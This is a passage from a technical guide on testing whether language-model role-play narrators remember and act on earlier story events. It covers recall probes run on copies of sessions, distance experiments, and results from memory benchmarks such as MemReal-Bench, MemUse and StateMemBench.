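In DeepSeek's shortest stories, removing ConWriter's record of changing events raised the density of contradictions from 0.13 to 0.75. Keeping the record but removing the structured checks raised it almost as much, to 0.68. The exact figures are uncertain because there were only 20 stories, but the second result looks like a failure to use the recorded information.

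### Consequences that quietly disappear

If a story never mentions Edda's hand again, no sentence in it contradicts the accident. *Finding Flawed Fictions* (2025), a test of whether models can detect plot holes, lists unresolved storylines as one kind of plot hole but tests only contradictions of established facts. But ConStory-Bench includes abandoned plot elements among its 19 error types. Its judge found one in a fantasy story by DeepSeek-V4-Flash, where the villains vow to lie in wait for the heroes and then never reappear. However, the judge's instructions cover only significant elements, and an injured hand may not seem significant.

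Abandoned elements are also the only type that can't be checked reliably in fixed windows, because a judge has to read the whole story to know that something never came back. Wan and Chen therefore still check for them across the full length. In NSTAgent's stories, a tenfold increase in length raised the number reported per story from about 0.4 to 0.9 for DeepSeek and from 1.1 to 1.8 for Luna. The longer books may have fewer abandoned elements for their length, or the judge may have missed most of them, as it did with contradictions in whole books.

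It is unclear how well a structured state keeps story elements from quietly disappearing. In DeepSeek's longest stories, the density of abandoned elements was 0.85 with the state and 1.18 with the summary. Luna's figures were 1.90 and 1.94, even though the state listed every open obligation it had recorded.

*EvolvingWorld* (2026), a framework for role-play in literary settings, explicitly has its judge check for threads that a story sets up but never returns to. However, the judge receives a summary of each scene instead of the full text. If the summary leaves out Edda's injury, the judge can't detect whether the story later ignores it.

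A more promising approach is to mark which earlier events should come up again. *Codified Foreshadowing-Payoff Text Generation* (2026) breaks stories into a setup, a trigger and a payoff. In *The Hound of the Baskervilles*, the setup is the theft of Sir Henry's boot, the trigger is the discovery of a hound that tracks by scent, and the payoff is the explanation that the thief needed the boot to train it. In Edda's story, the setup would be the accident, the trigger would be the rope, and the payoff would be her failure to climb it. A checker could then look for triggers without payoffs, much as a tester examines opportunity turns. It would still miss stories in which the model never gives Edda anything to climb, because they contain no trigger.

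## Asking the model outside the story what it remembers

If Tobin hands Edda his horse on turn 42, the transcript doesn't show whether the model could no longer report her lie about the letter, or could have reported it but didn't use it in the scene. A recall probe helps distinguish these cases. The tester makes a copy of the session and, outside the fiction, asks the model a direct question about the story there.

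### How a recall probe works

1. Just before the narrator replies on turn 42, the tester saves everything that the software is about to send to the model: the instructions, the summary, the recent turns and any retrieved memories.
2. In a copy of this input, the tester replaces the player's request for the horse with an instruction to leave the fiction, such as "Pause the story and answer as yourself, not as the narrator. If the story doesn't say, reply that you don't know."
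3. The tester adds one question and records the answer.
4. The tester discards the copy. The original session continues with the player's request, and the narrator never receives the question.

The copy is a second request with a different last message. The tester can make a new copy for every question and ask each question several times.

*ContextEcho* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used this procedure on long programming sessions. The researchers copied each session at several points, told the model to "set the coding task aside for a moment", and asked about things like its favourite programming language. They were studying changes in how the model presents itself, but the same steps work for memory. *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) used an earlier version of the idea. The researchers had two chatbots talk for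 eight rounds, then replaced the message in each round with a test question and had the model reply again.

The copy has to end before the narrator's reply. If that reply is included and shows Tobin cheerfully handing over the reins, the model may infer from its own text that he trusts her.

The probe also has to use the same retrieved memories that the narrator had. If the software searches its store again, a question that mentions the letter could retrieve the note about the lie, even though the player's request for a horse did not. The model would then pass the probe using information that the narrator never received. Sumida and colleagues avoided this in their test of Mem0, a widely used memory system, by retrieving memories once, for the user's actual remark, and reusing them for every direct question.

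### Questions about Tobin's trust

| Type | Question | What it checks |
|---|---|---|
| Open | What does Tobin think of the player's character, and why? | Whether the model brings up the lie without a hint |
| Cued | What did Edda tell Tobin about his letter, and was it true? | Whether it can report the lie when the question points to it |
| Status | Does Tobin trust Edda at this point in the story? | Whether it knows that the distrust is still in force |
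| Prediction | If Edda asked to borrow something valuable, how would Tobin respond? | Whether it can work out what the distrust implies |
| Forced choice | Which is true now? (a) Tobin trusts Edda as much as when they arrived. (b) He distrusts her because she lied about opening his letter. (c) He distrusts her because she gambled away his wages. (d) He distrusts her because she told the miller his secret. | Whether it recognises the right answer |
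| False item | Why did Edda sell Tobin's knife? | Whether it accepts an event that never happened |

Each question needs its own copy because the later questions give away the answers to the earlier ones. In its open answer, the model may leave out the lie and describe Tobin's fondness for Edda instead, even if it remembers both. The cued question shows whether it can report the lie at all.

A model might also choose (b) without remembering anything, because a lie about a letter is a likely cause of trouble in a story about a courier. The control runs, in which Edda never lies, show how often this happens. Let *c* be the share of full runs in which the model chooses (b), and *g* the share of control runs in which it does. If the model really remembers the lie in a share *K* of the full runs and guesses in the rest, then

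*c* = *K* + (1 − *K*)*g*, and so *K* = (*c* − *g*) / (1 − *g*)

With invented results of 18 out of 20 full runs and 5 out of 20 control runs, *K* is (0.90 − 0.25) / 0.75, or about 87 per cent.

The false item tests for a different problem. If the model explains why Edda sold a knife she never sold, it may be accepting any premise in a question, so its answer to the cued question deserves less credit. Models do invent memories. Sumida and colleagues found invented details in 17 of 72 conversational replies by GPT-4.1-mini, a small model from 2025, even though the whole history was in its context.

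### Why the question must stay out of the live session

If the tester asked these questions in the live session, the questions and answers would stay in the context. When Edda asks Tobin to vouch for her on turn 82, the narrator would have a plain statement from turn 42 that he distrusts her. The test would then measure whether the narrator uses that more recent reminder rather than the event from turn 17.

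Even a vague reminder can have a large effect. In *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?*, Zhao, Hong and colleagues (2025) had a user state a preference, added unrelated conversation, and then had the user ask for a recommendation. In some runs they also told the model to consider the user's earlier preferences, without saying what those were. The table shows how often restaurant recommendations fit the preference.

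| Model | 10 turns later | With reminder | 300 turns later | With reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7% | 45% | 2% | 2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7% | 91% | 9% | 5% |
| GPT-o1-preview | 50% | 98% | 14% | 98% |

These models date from 2024, and newer ones may depend less on reminders. But Ding and colleagues, whose tests included models from 2025 and 2026, found that inserting one exchange of about 78 tokens changed how nearly all the models they tested answered later questions.

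Adding a reminder to a copy of the session can show whether the model is still able to use an earlier event. Suppose Tobin lends the horse in the original, but asks for a pledge in a copy where the tester has added "Consider what has happened between these characters." The narrator could evidently use the lie but did not do so unprompted. GPT-o1-preview's rise from 14 to 98 per cent with a reminder fits this pattern. The other two models did not improve with the reminder after 300 turns, so they may have lost track of the preference altogether.

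### The chain from input to narration

A consequence normally has to pass through five links before it shapes the narration, and the tester can check each of them.

| Link | Check on turn 42 | What a failure means |
|---|---|---|
| Present in the input | Search the saved input for the lie or the broken seal | The software dropped the event, lost it in a summary or did not retrieve it |
| Reported when asked | Ask the cued question about the letter | The event is in the text, but the model can't report it |
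| Current status known | Ask whether Tobin trusts Edda now | The model knows what happened but is wrong about whether it still matters |
| Implication drawn | Ask how Tobin would respond to a request for something valuable | The model knows about the distrust but doesn't connect it with lending |
| Narration affected | Grade the narrator's actual reply | The model can predict the right response but writes a different one |

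The result counts as forgetting if the lie is missing from the input or the model can't report it, and as a failure of use if the model doesn't draw the implication or doesn't narrate it. A wrong status is harder to classify, but it counts as forgetting because the model remembers the lie but not the distrust, which is the consequence. It is worth recording separately because a larger context window wouldn't fix it. The input can't always be checked, since some compacted histories, such as OpenAI's, are unreadable. In those cases, a wrong answer doesn't show whether the summary lost the event or the model failed to report it.

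Models often get the current status wrong. For *HorizonBench*, Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026) generated six months of conversation for each of 360 simulated users, whose preferences sometimes changed after a life event. In one example, a user who enjoys Socratic discussion becomes a chief executive and starts to prefer direct advice. She mentions the new job but never says that her preference has changed.

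The test has 4,245 questions with five possible responses each. When a preference has changed, one of the wrong responses suits the old preference. For all 25 models, this response made up more than a quarter of the errors, the share expected if errors were spread evenly across the four wrong responses. The most accurate model, Claude Opus 4.5, got 52.8 per cent of the questions right.

Li and colleagues made the test hard by keeping only questions that five models had answered wrongly without the history. The models also had to infer the new preference. When one added sentence stated the change, the accuracy of two of the newest models rose by 11 to 22 points. A role-play narrator could make the same kind of error by treating Tobin as reconciled with Edda because he joked with her at supper, or by keeping him cold toward her after she has taken a beating to protect him.

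*Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?* (2025) compares what models predict their characters will do with what those characters do in the Trust Game, in which one player decides how much money to hand to another, who may keep it. The tester can make the same comparison for Tobin by asking in a copy of the session whether he would lend the horse, and then letting the original session continue.

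Counting how many cases pass each step shows where a fix would help most. In an invented example, the tester checks 100 opportunity turns. The lie is in the input on 90 of them. The model reports it on 84, gives the right status on 78, predicts a wary response on 70 and narrates one on 35. Better summaries and retrieval could directly fix only the 10 turns where the lie was missing from the input, while on 35 turns the model predicted a wary response but didn't narrate it.

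Some turns won't fit the chain. For example, Tobin may refuse the horse even though the model failed every question, so the control runs matter here too. Passing the questions also has limited meaning, because a question about the letter cues the model that the letter matters, and nothing in the player's request for a horse does.

### MemReal-Bench: direct questions and live situations

Jia and colleagues built MemReal-Bench to compare these two abilities in long conversations between users and fictional characters. It has 511 direct questions about the past and 310 situations in which the past should affect the character's reply. They generated the conversations from patterns in a month of real interactions. In one example, a user once asked to be left alone when upset, and more recently was nervous about an interview. When the user says they feel low today, a character who draws on that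 shared history asks about the interview.

One condition puts the right memories directly into the prompt, which removes the problem of finding them. In this condition, the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered 96.67 per cent of the direct questions correctly but used the memories in only 50.65 per cent of the situations.

| What the reply should draw on | Situations | Use with the right memories | Use with no memories |
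|---|---|---|---|
| Past facts and events | 143 | 53.85% | 7.69% |
| Rules of the story's world | 33 | 63.64% | 3.03% |
| The relationship | 47 | 42.55% | 6.38% |
| The character's principles and habits | 52 | 61.54% | 15.38% |
| The user's preferences | 35 | 20.00% | 11.43% |
| All | 310 | 50.65% | 8.71% |

The last column shows how often a reply earned credit by luck. Tobin's distrust falls under relationships, where the model used the memory in 20 of 47 situations. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 30 to 57 per cent.

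The direct questions accompany only the 176 situations that concern facts or the rules of the world. In those situations, the model used the memories 56 per cent of the time, a gap of 41 points. When it had answered every accompanying question correctly, it still used them 55.6 per cent of the time. Situations about relationships had no direct questions, so nobody checked whether the model could have reported those memories.

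The instructions may explain part of the gap. The direct questions came with instructions not to role-play and to piece the answer together from whatever history the model had, while the situations came with instructions to reply naturally in character. A recall probe differs from ordinary narration in much the same way, and a model that searches its context only when told to will do better on the probe than in narration.

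Jia and colleagues also grouped the situations by how far into the history they came. The table includes results for MindMem, their own memory system.

| Sessions | Situations | Use with the right memories | Use with MindMem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–15 | 84 | 51.2% | 58.3% |
| 16–30 | 112 | 52.7% | 53.6% |
| 31–43 | 114 | 48.2% | 64.9% |

Neither column shows a steady decline. With around 100 situations in each group, differences of ten points could easily be due to chance. Jia and colleagues also warn that the groups contain different kinds of situations, so the figures don't isolate the effect of a longer history. When the prompt supplies the right memory directly, the memory's age should matter little anyway.

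MindMem did better overall than the condition that supplied the right memories. It used them in 59.03 per cent of situations, although it answered fewer direct questions (82.58 per cent). Before each reply, a small trained model reads notes on the character, the user and their relationship, selects memories, and writes a short suggestion about what the reply should take into account. This may help because the suggestion states what the memory implies now. But MindMem also gave the model more background than the other condition, which could explain some of the gain.

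MindMem failed in 127 of the 310 situations. Jia and colleagues took 100 failed replies, with a quota for each of the five categories, and checked whether the memory was in the model's input. It was missing in 36 cases and present in 64, which better retrieval alone would not have fixed. The audit didn't include direct questions to the model, so those 64 failures could have occurred at any of the later links.

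### MemUse: facts that the model can report but doesn't mention

In *MemUse*, Sumida and colleagues found 72 moments in real conversations with their diary chatbot when a user referred to an earlier conversation, 62 with a remark like "as I mentioned" and 10 with a question like "do you remember?" They then wrote 316 questions about the facts behind these moments.

In one case, a user planned to relax with the music the chatbot had recommended. GPT-4.1-mini had the whole history in its context, but replied only that this sounded like a perfect way to unwind. When asked directly, the same model with the same context named Bruno Mars and four Japanese musicians.

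The model answered 78.8 per cent of the questions correctly, but its conversational replies mentioned only 7.9 per cent of the facts. Of the 72 replies, 28 were generic, 19 recalled only the gist, and six used the earlier details correctly. With only a summary of the past, the model answered 44.9 per cent of the questions correctly and its replies also mentioned 7.9 per cent of the facts, so more memory didn't help it mention more of them.

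Two newer models showed the same pattern:

| Model | Questions answered correctly | Facts mentioned in replies | Replies that show memory of the topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 78.8% | 7.9% | 22.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 82.9% | 13.6% | 52.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.3% | 7.6% | 37.0% |

Sumida and colleagues also tested whether the model would use facts it had just listed. They first asked GPT-4.1-mini to pick out up to five details from the history that related to the user's remark. In a second request, they included this list as notes and asked for the reply. The list contained the right details in 48 cases, but the reply left them out in 37 of those (77 per cent), so these failures clearly came after recall.

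MindMem's suggestions seem to have worked better than these lists, possibly because the lists gave facts without guidance on how to use them. The two studies used different models and measures, so the comparison is only suggestive. Edda's session could compare the two approaches directly. On turn 42, half the runs would receive the note "Edda lied to Tobin about his letter", and the other half would receive "Tobin distrusts Edda and won't lend her anything valuable without a pledge." If only the second note changed the scene, the narrator's difficulty would be in inferring the consequence from the fact.

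The wording of the user's remark also mattered. GPT-4.1-mini's replies showed memory of the topic about half the time after "do you remember?" but only about a fifth of the time after "as I mentioned". The player's lines in Edda's script contain neither phrase, so they might prompt even less recall. But a narrator has to decide whether Tobin lends the horse, whereas a diary chatbot can always reply with only a sympathetic remark.

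### Does a good reply need to mention the fact?

The figure of 7.9 per cent exaggerates the problem, because the chatbot's instructions set a target of one or two sentences, and a friend who heard about the music plan wouldn't recite all five names. With 316 facts spread over 72 moments, a chatbot that mentioned exactly one relevant fact each time would score 23 per cent. GPT-4.1-mini mentioned about 25 facts in all, roughly a third of the 72 it would have mentioned at one per moment.

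Sumida and colleagues therefore use a milder test as their main measure, which is whether the reply shows any memory of the topic. On this measure, GPT-4.1-mini's gap between recall and use shrinks from 71 points to 57. The gap is 31 points for GPT-5.5 and 35 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These gaps are still large, but they compare a share of questions with a share of replies, and judges differ widely on the milder measure.

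The milder measure can also give scores that are too high. In a rerun with GPT-5.5, Sumida and colleagues told the model to look for references to earlier conversations and include specific details. Its score rose by 24.7 points with the full history, but also by 16.4 points with only a summary, which left out most of the details. They suspect the judge gave credit for phrases such as "as you mentioned".

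Mentioning the past more often isn't always an improvement either. The diary chatbot brought up an earlier topic without a cue 70 times, and a judge rated 32 of these reminders as invited by the conversation, 29 as loosely related and nine as badly timed. In one badly timed case, the chatbot brought up the illness of the user's son just after the user had said good night. Satisfaction fell by about half a standard deviation after badly timed reminders, but this estimate is uncertain, with a 95 per cent interval from a drop of 1.17 to a rise of 0.21. Well-timed reminders did not measurably raise satisfaction.

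Models can also use a memory when the situation doesn't call for one. *RealCompanion* (2026), a benchmark based on long-term real conversations, includes cases that need no memory. When the model had earlier material in its context, its replies drew on that material in 51 to 61 per cent of these cases. A narrator that does this could do well on opportunity turns but also bring up Edda's hand needlessly during the gossip about the wedding.

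### Why the gap does not prove softening

Suppose a narrator reports in every copy that Edda's hand is crushed, but still lets her climb the rope in half of the runs. The narrator may be sparing the player, or it may be failing to use what it remembers. The model in MemReal-Bench used only about half of the memories in its prompt, and most of those memories had nothing to do with sparing anyone.

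The facts in *MemUse* are often neutral. One user had made jelly from a lot of lemons a friend gave them, and the family enjoyed it. Omitting the jelly from a reply doesn't benefit the user. If a model leaves out lemons and music that it can easily report, it may leave out a crushed hand for the same reason, whatever that is.

Mirrored events can show whether the gap is larger for bad consequences. Neither MemReal-Bench nor *MemUse* sorts its memories by whether they help or hurt the user, so their results do not rule out softening.

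## Experiments that vary the distance between an event and its effect

Suppose a narrator usually accounts for Edda's crushed hand near turn 40 but seldom near turn 80. The cause could be the greater distance from the accident. It could also be that the session is twice as long, that two more nights have passed, or that Edda has since haggled with Maren, asked for Tobin's horse and offered herself as militia captain. A distance experiment keeps the wording of the accident and the rope scene the same and changes only the text around them.

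### What changes along with distance

Distance can mean the number of tokens, turns or other events between the accident and the rope. The obvious ways to change this distance also tend to change the story time that passes, the total length of the input, and the accident's position in the input.

| Change to the script | What else changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Move the accident from turn 6 to turn 30 | The accident's position in the text; the nights and other planted events that follow it | Total length |
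| Move the rope from turn 38 to turn 78 | Total length; nights; the scenes with Maren, Tobin and the militia now come in between | Text before the accident |
| Add 40 filler turns between the two | Total length | Text before the accident; nights and planted events, if the filler contains none |

Some of this overlap is unavoidable. If *b* is the amount of text before the accident, *d* the amount between the accident and the rope, and *L* the total, then

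*L* = *b* + *d*

Changing one of these quantities always changes at least one other, so isolating distance requires comparing three versions. Three more versions can separate the remaining quantities. The grid assumes 300 tokens per turn, except in the version with long turns.

| Version | Turns before the accident | Turns between | Tokens between | Rival events | Nights between |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
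| Base | 5 | 30 | 9,000 | 0 | 2 |
| Long gap | 5 | 120 | 36,000 | 0 | 2 |
| Long opening | 95 | 30 | 9,000 | 0 | 2 |
| Long turns | 5 | 30 | 36,000 | 0 | 2 |
| Rival events | 5 | 120 | 36,000 | 8 | 2 |
| More nights | 5 | 30 | 9,000 | 0 | 8 |

The long gap and the long opening contain the same 125 turns of filler, but the accident comes at a different point in each. If only the long gap lowers the score, the cause is distance. If both lower it equally, the cause is total length. If only the long opening lowers it, the cause is the amount of text before the accident.

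Comparing long turns with the long gap shows whether the number of turns matters when the number of tokens is the same. Examples of rival events are another villager's broken wrist and a sprain in Edda's ankle. The extra nights test whether the narrator lets the hand heal too soon. Crushed bones need weeks to heal, so the correct grade is the same after eight nights as after two.

The filler has to come from a recorded session with every mention of the hand removed, because otherwise a longer gap would contain more reminders. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026), which tests how well models use a person's past activity, has this problem. It measures distance in both days and tokens, but early evidence has more chances to recur, so its most distant cases may depend on repeated preferences rather than one old fact.

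### Reading the curves

At each distance, the tester measures recall (how often the model reports the injury in a copy of the session) and use (how often the narration reflects it). The shapes of the two curves suggest different causes.

| Pattern | Likely cause | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Recall and use fall together | Forgetting | Search the saved input for the accident |
| Use falls and recall stays high | Failure of use that grows with distance | Add a reminder in a copy of the session |
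| Both drop suddenly | The software cut off or compacted the text | See whether the drop moves when the limit changes |
| Use is low from the first turns and stays flat | Something other than distance | Put the rope scene directly after the accident |

Real results will often mix these patterns. In this invented example, recall is nearly perfect and use is poor from the start:

| Turns between | Recall | Use |
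|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 60% |
| 30 | 99% | 55% |
| 120 | 95% | 25% |

After 120 turns, the narration does not reflect the injury in 75 per cent of runs. The rate is already 40 per cent with no gap, so distance accounts for the other 35 points. Forgetting can explain at most five of those, because recall fell by only five points. The remaining 30 points are an increase in runs where the model remembers the injury but does not use it in the narration.

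*Memory in the Loop* (2026) contains a deliberate example of the sudden drop. Its agent sees only the last four messages of a trip-planning conversation. The user states five constraints in the first three turns, and all five are outside the window by the time the agent has to recall them. The baseline agent scores zero out of five because of the window, not the model's ability.

A gradual decline can also come from the software. *OPEN-THEATRE* (2025), a toolkit for interactive drama, multiplies the retrieval score of a memory from an earlier scene by

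1 / (1 + 0.25 × number of scenes ago)

A memory from four scenes ago therefore keeps half its score. If the context has room for only some memories, Edda's accident will appear less and less often as newer ones are added, whichever model narrates.

Ordinary assistant conversations provide a real example of the low flat line. *ProactBench* (Harfi, Salimi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models use, without being asked, details that a user mentioned earlier. In one conversation, the user has finished preparing for an event and will load the car tomorrow. A good reply suggests packing in reverse order, so that the projector stand comes out first. At this closing stage, the best of 16 models, GPT-5.5, passed 37 per cent of the checks, and 14 models passed fewer than 20 per cent. Scores did not fall as the detail became more distant, but the conversations had at most about ten turns, so the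 flat line covers a short range. The results from Jia and colleagues by session range were also roughly flat, over a longer history.

Testing over a short range can hide a decline. In *When Stories Evolve*, Chen and colleagues found that stopping their simulations after ten steps would have missed 37 per cent of the first contradictions that one family of models produced by step 20, and 56 per cent of those from a group of frontier models. Real conversations depend on messages from much further back. *Where Did the Evidence Go?* (2026) examines questions that require several pieces of evidence from a long conversation. Half of the supporting messages came at least 380 turns before the end.

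### Neutral text and competing statements

The best template for the grid is a November 2026 experiment on small language models. Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, hid a statement such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" in a text and asked for the code at the end. The total length and the statement's position stayed fixed, while the surrounding text was either neutral (random words, random numbers or one repeated sentence) or a series of similar statements about secret codes.

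Neutral text barely reduced accuracy. Qwen2.5-1.5B, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, answered at least 96 per cent of the questions correctly with up to 32,000 tokens of neutral text. With competing statements, its accuracy was between 11 and 21 per cent at lengths from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens.

Most of the drop in scores came from statements that gave the same item a different code. In texts of up to about 2,000 tokens, the five models scored 97 to 100 per cent when no other statement gave a code for the river, and 25 to 52 per cent when at least one did. Codes for other items made little difference at these lengths. Liu could not test the effect of codes for other items alone in longer texts, because every text of 4,096 tokens or more also contained at least one conflicting code for the river.

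The explanation probably lies in attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs each earlier token when it writes the next one. The share of attention that goes to the evidence is

*a*\* = e^(*s*\*) / (e^(*s*\*) + Σ e^(*s*ⱼ))

where *s*\* is the evidence's score and the *s*ⱼ are the scores of everything else. Suppose e^(*s*\*) is 100 and each of 1,000 filler tokens contributes 0.01 to the sum. The evidence gets 100/110, or 91 per cent of the attention. Four rival statements that contribute 80 each reduce this to 100/430, or 23 per cent. (These numbers are invented.) Across 126,473 trials, the attention left on the evidence explained 35 to 58 per cent of the variation in how much performance suffered, depending on the model, while length explained 2 to 8 per cent. Liu measured attention but did not alter it, so the result does not prove that lost attention causes the errors.

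In Edda's session, gossip about a wedding is neutral text, and another villager's broken wrist is like a code for a different item. A sentence in which Edda ties a knot with both hands is the closest match to a rival code. The narrator can write such a sentence by mistake, and it then conflicts with the accident for the rest of the session. Consistency may therefore decline as a live session gets longer, even when length itself does no harm. A tester can measure the effect of these mistakes by inserting one such sentence into half of the recorded histories.

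Tests with larger models and more natural texts give some support to the same idea. *MUDDLE* (2026) tested GPT-5-mini on questions about a document, with other documents of matched length added. Documents on the same topic lowered its accuracy more than random ones did, but the effect was small and varied between models. *Separating Semantic Competition from Context Length in RAG Reading* (2026) also keeps the length and number of passages fixed while varying how strongly they compete with the question.

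Liu's results also show that hidden filler and blank space are poor ways to create distance, so filler for a role-play should be ordinary story text. Du and colleagues had earlier hidden the filler from the model while still counting it in the word positions, and concluded that length alone does harm. Liu repeated this with the secret codes. At 32,000 tokens, hiding the filler lowered Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy by 46 points, while leaving the same filler visible did not lower it. On a general knowledge exam, the same model scored 59 per cent without filler, 58 per cent with about 4,000 tokens of neutral text, and 36 per cent with as much white space.

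### When the question shares no words with the event

A recall probe that asks about Edda's "hand" repeats a word from the description of the accident, so the model can find the right passage by matching words. The player's line on turn 38 mentions only a rope and a loft. This difference alone could keep recall high while the model's use of the accident falls with distance.

*NoLiMa* (2025) tests models without this help. A long text includes a sentence such as "Then Stuart mentioned that he has been vegan for years", and the question is which character cannot eat brandade. To answer, the model has to know that brandade contains fish, which vegans don't eat. With 32,000 tokens of text, 11 of the 13 models tested scored less than half their scores on short texts.

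Newer models do much better. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues, 2026) reruns part of the test with texts of 10,000 to a million characters. The longest text exceeds 200,000 tokens, equivalent to more than 650 turns of role-play. The easier question is who cannot eat fish-based meals, which requires one inference instead of two.

| Model | One inference, shortest text | One inference, longest text | Two inferences, shortest text | Two inferences, longest text |
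|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 94% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 100% | 69% | 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 56% | 88% | 50% |
| GLM-5.2 | 100% | 50% | 63% | 25% |

The longest text for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 700,000 characters, the most that would fit in its context window. Each percentage is based on only 16 cases, so GPT-5's 94 per cent means it got one wrong. The test did not include the newest models, such as GPT-6 Astra, but the result for GPT-5, released in August 2025, already shows that a long text need not prevent this kind of inference.

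Gemini 3 Flash's results show why it matters to test the shortest distance too. Its two-inference score varied between 56 and 94 per cent with no clear trend as the text grew longer, so anyone who tested only the longest text might have blamed length for errors that were just as common in short ones. When Banerjee and colleagues also asked for the line numbers that supported the answer, its average score over all 15 lengths rose from 74 to 88 per cent. The model could evidently find some facts it had not used before. The same request made GPT-4o perform worse, so it isn't a general remedy.

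Real conversations contain many connections of this kind. In *Where Did the Evidence Go?*, 63 per cent of the supporting messages shared no meaningful word with the question. A tester should therefore ask two questions about Edda in separate copies of the session, one that mentions her hand and one that asks only whether she could climb a rope. If answers to the first question stay correct as the distance grows while answers to the second get worse, the model can still report the injury but no longer connects it with the climb.

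### Outdated facts in short and long conversations

A consequence can also change during the gap. If Edda repays fifteen of the forty silver she borrowed, the narrator has to remember the loan, notice the repayment and work out that she owes twenty-five. *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, August 2026) introduces StateMemBench, which tests this in conversations about research, shopping and personal finance.

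Each scenario starts as a list of changes, which software replays to compute the correct answer. The software also applies simple rules that imitate careless readers, such as trusting the value that the conversation mentions most often, or repeating an old total after one of its parts has changed. If a rule gives a different answer, the software records it as a possible wrong answer. The model never sees the list of possible answers, but if it replies that Edda still owes Maren forty silver, the grader can tell that it missed the repayment. Some scenarios test the opposite error, changing a value that should stay the same. For example, Edda might pay Tobin fifteen silver, which doesn't affect her debt to Maren.

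| Set | Scenarios | Typical length | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, correct | Qwen-3.5-9B, correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 190 | 165 turns, about 3,000 tokens | 13.2% | 13.7% |
| Long | 44, with three questions each | 599 turns, about 7,000 to 15,000 tokens | 17.4% | 16.7% |

Both models had the whole conversation in their context. They did slightly better on the long set, but the difference is small enough to be chance. About 65 per cent of all their answers were wrong answers prepared in advance. Scores were low and barely changed with length, which suggests that the models' main difficulty was keeping track of changes. Both models are small or inexpensive, and Fan and colleagues turned their reasoning off, so stronger models may score much higher.

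The comparison has some of the problems that the grid is meant to solve. Each long scenario combines three threads, so it has more tokens, more turns and more competing facts, and the model must answer a question in three parts. If the scores had fallen, any of these differences could have been the cause. The turns are also very short, at around 20 tokens each, so even the longest conversations contain no more text than 50 turns of role-play.

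Fan and colleagues also looked at an easier set of questions from another benchmark, in which the model received only the conversations that contained the evidence. DeepSeek-V4-Flash got 36 of 306 questions wrong. Judges from two model families agreed that 16 of these errors came from using an outdated or incomplete version of the facts. The problem therefore persisted without the irrelevant text, although human annotators tended to assign fewer errors to this category than the judges did.

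### The number of things to track

A low accumulation score can result from the distance between an event and its effect or from the number of consequences in force. Drożdż and Heilbron (2026), in *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*, used very short stories to separate these explanations. A character tidies a room and moves objects between boxes, drawers and bags, and the reader has to say where one object ended up. The stories range in complexity from one object in one place to four objects and four places.

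More complex stories are also longer, so the researchers asked about some objects that had moved early in the story and others that had moved near the end. The 48 people in the study, who did not see the most complex stories, became less accurate as complexity rose. When they wrote the answer themselves, their accuracy fell from 87 per cent to 65 per cent. How recently the object had moved made no clear difference.

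Two models from 2024 with about 70 billion parameters, Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5, stayed near 100 per cent at every level. Smaller models showed the human pattern, and the effect of complexity shrank as model size increased. So a current narrator can probably keep the four consequences on turn 158 apart when the facts are simple and close together. But the stories were only a few sentences long, and an object's location is easier to state than how far Tobin trusts Edda.

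*If an LLM Were a Character, Would It Know Its Own Story?* (Fan, Huang and colleagues, March 2025) introduced LIFESTATE-BENCH, which gives a model one episode at a time from *Hamlet*, with the names changed, or from a set of newly written scripts. After each episode, the model answers questions as one of the characters. With the full text of the earlier episodes of *Hamlet*, DeepSeek R1 scored 86 out of 100 on questions about the character's own identity, 63 on past events and 59 on changing relationships. GPT-4-turbo scored 84, 62 and 54.

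Scores on all three kinds of question generally fell as the episodes went on, and questions about relationships were the hardest. But this breakdown covers only Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024. The questions also differed from episode to episode and mostly concerned the episode that had just ended. A lower score late in the play may mean that the later questions were harder or that the input had grown longer. It doesn't show that the model had lost an event from the first act. Measuring that would require asking the same question about the first act after every later episode.

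### From questions to narration

Nobody seems to have published the full grid for role-play. Most of the experiments above grade the model's answer to a question, so the model can infer from the question that something in the text matters. *StoryBench* (2025) comes closer to a game, because earlier choices affect later outcomes over many turns, but the model's task is to make good choices as a player. A narrator has to decide without prompting that Edda's hand should make her fall.

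Zhao and colleagues' study of restaurant recommendations is the closest published case of testing whether a model uses earlier information unprompted at different distances. GPT-o1-preview followed the user's preference much less often after the longer gap, but almost always followed it when reminded. This pattern would be expected if the model retained the preference but used it less often as the gap grew. However, the result comes from one 2024 model, and the longer gap increased turns, tokens and total length together, so their effects can't be separated.

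Judging by the results with questions, a strong current model will probably still report the crushed hand after 120 turns of neutral filler. It is much less certain that its narration will still be consistent with the injury. Contradictory sentences in the history should do more harm than filler.

The experiment would need fairly little computation, because the histories are recorded and the narrator writes only the last reply. With about 80 runs of each version, it would detect a fall from 80 to 60 per cent four times out of five. For all six versions this comes to 480 replies and about 14 million tokens of input, and adding one recall probe per run doubles both. The runs should use several sets of filler and more than one kind of injury, because results from a single history would show little about the effect of distance in general. The judge also has to be equally accurate at every distance,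 which the tester can check with planted passages.

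## What summaries and memory systems lose

The distance experiments leave the accident in the text, but a game that compacts its sessions replaces it with a summary. Suppose the software compacts Edda's session after turns 50, 100 and 150, and each time keeps only the summary and the turns that follow. In this invented example, the summaries describe her hand as follows:

| After turn | The summary's sentence about the hand |
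|---|---|
| 50 | "A cart wheel crushed Edda's left hand, and she cannot grip with it." |
| 100 | "Edda hurt her left hand in an accident with a cart." |
| 150 | "Edda is recovering from an injury." |

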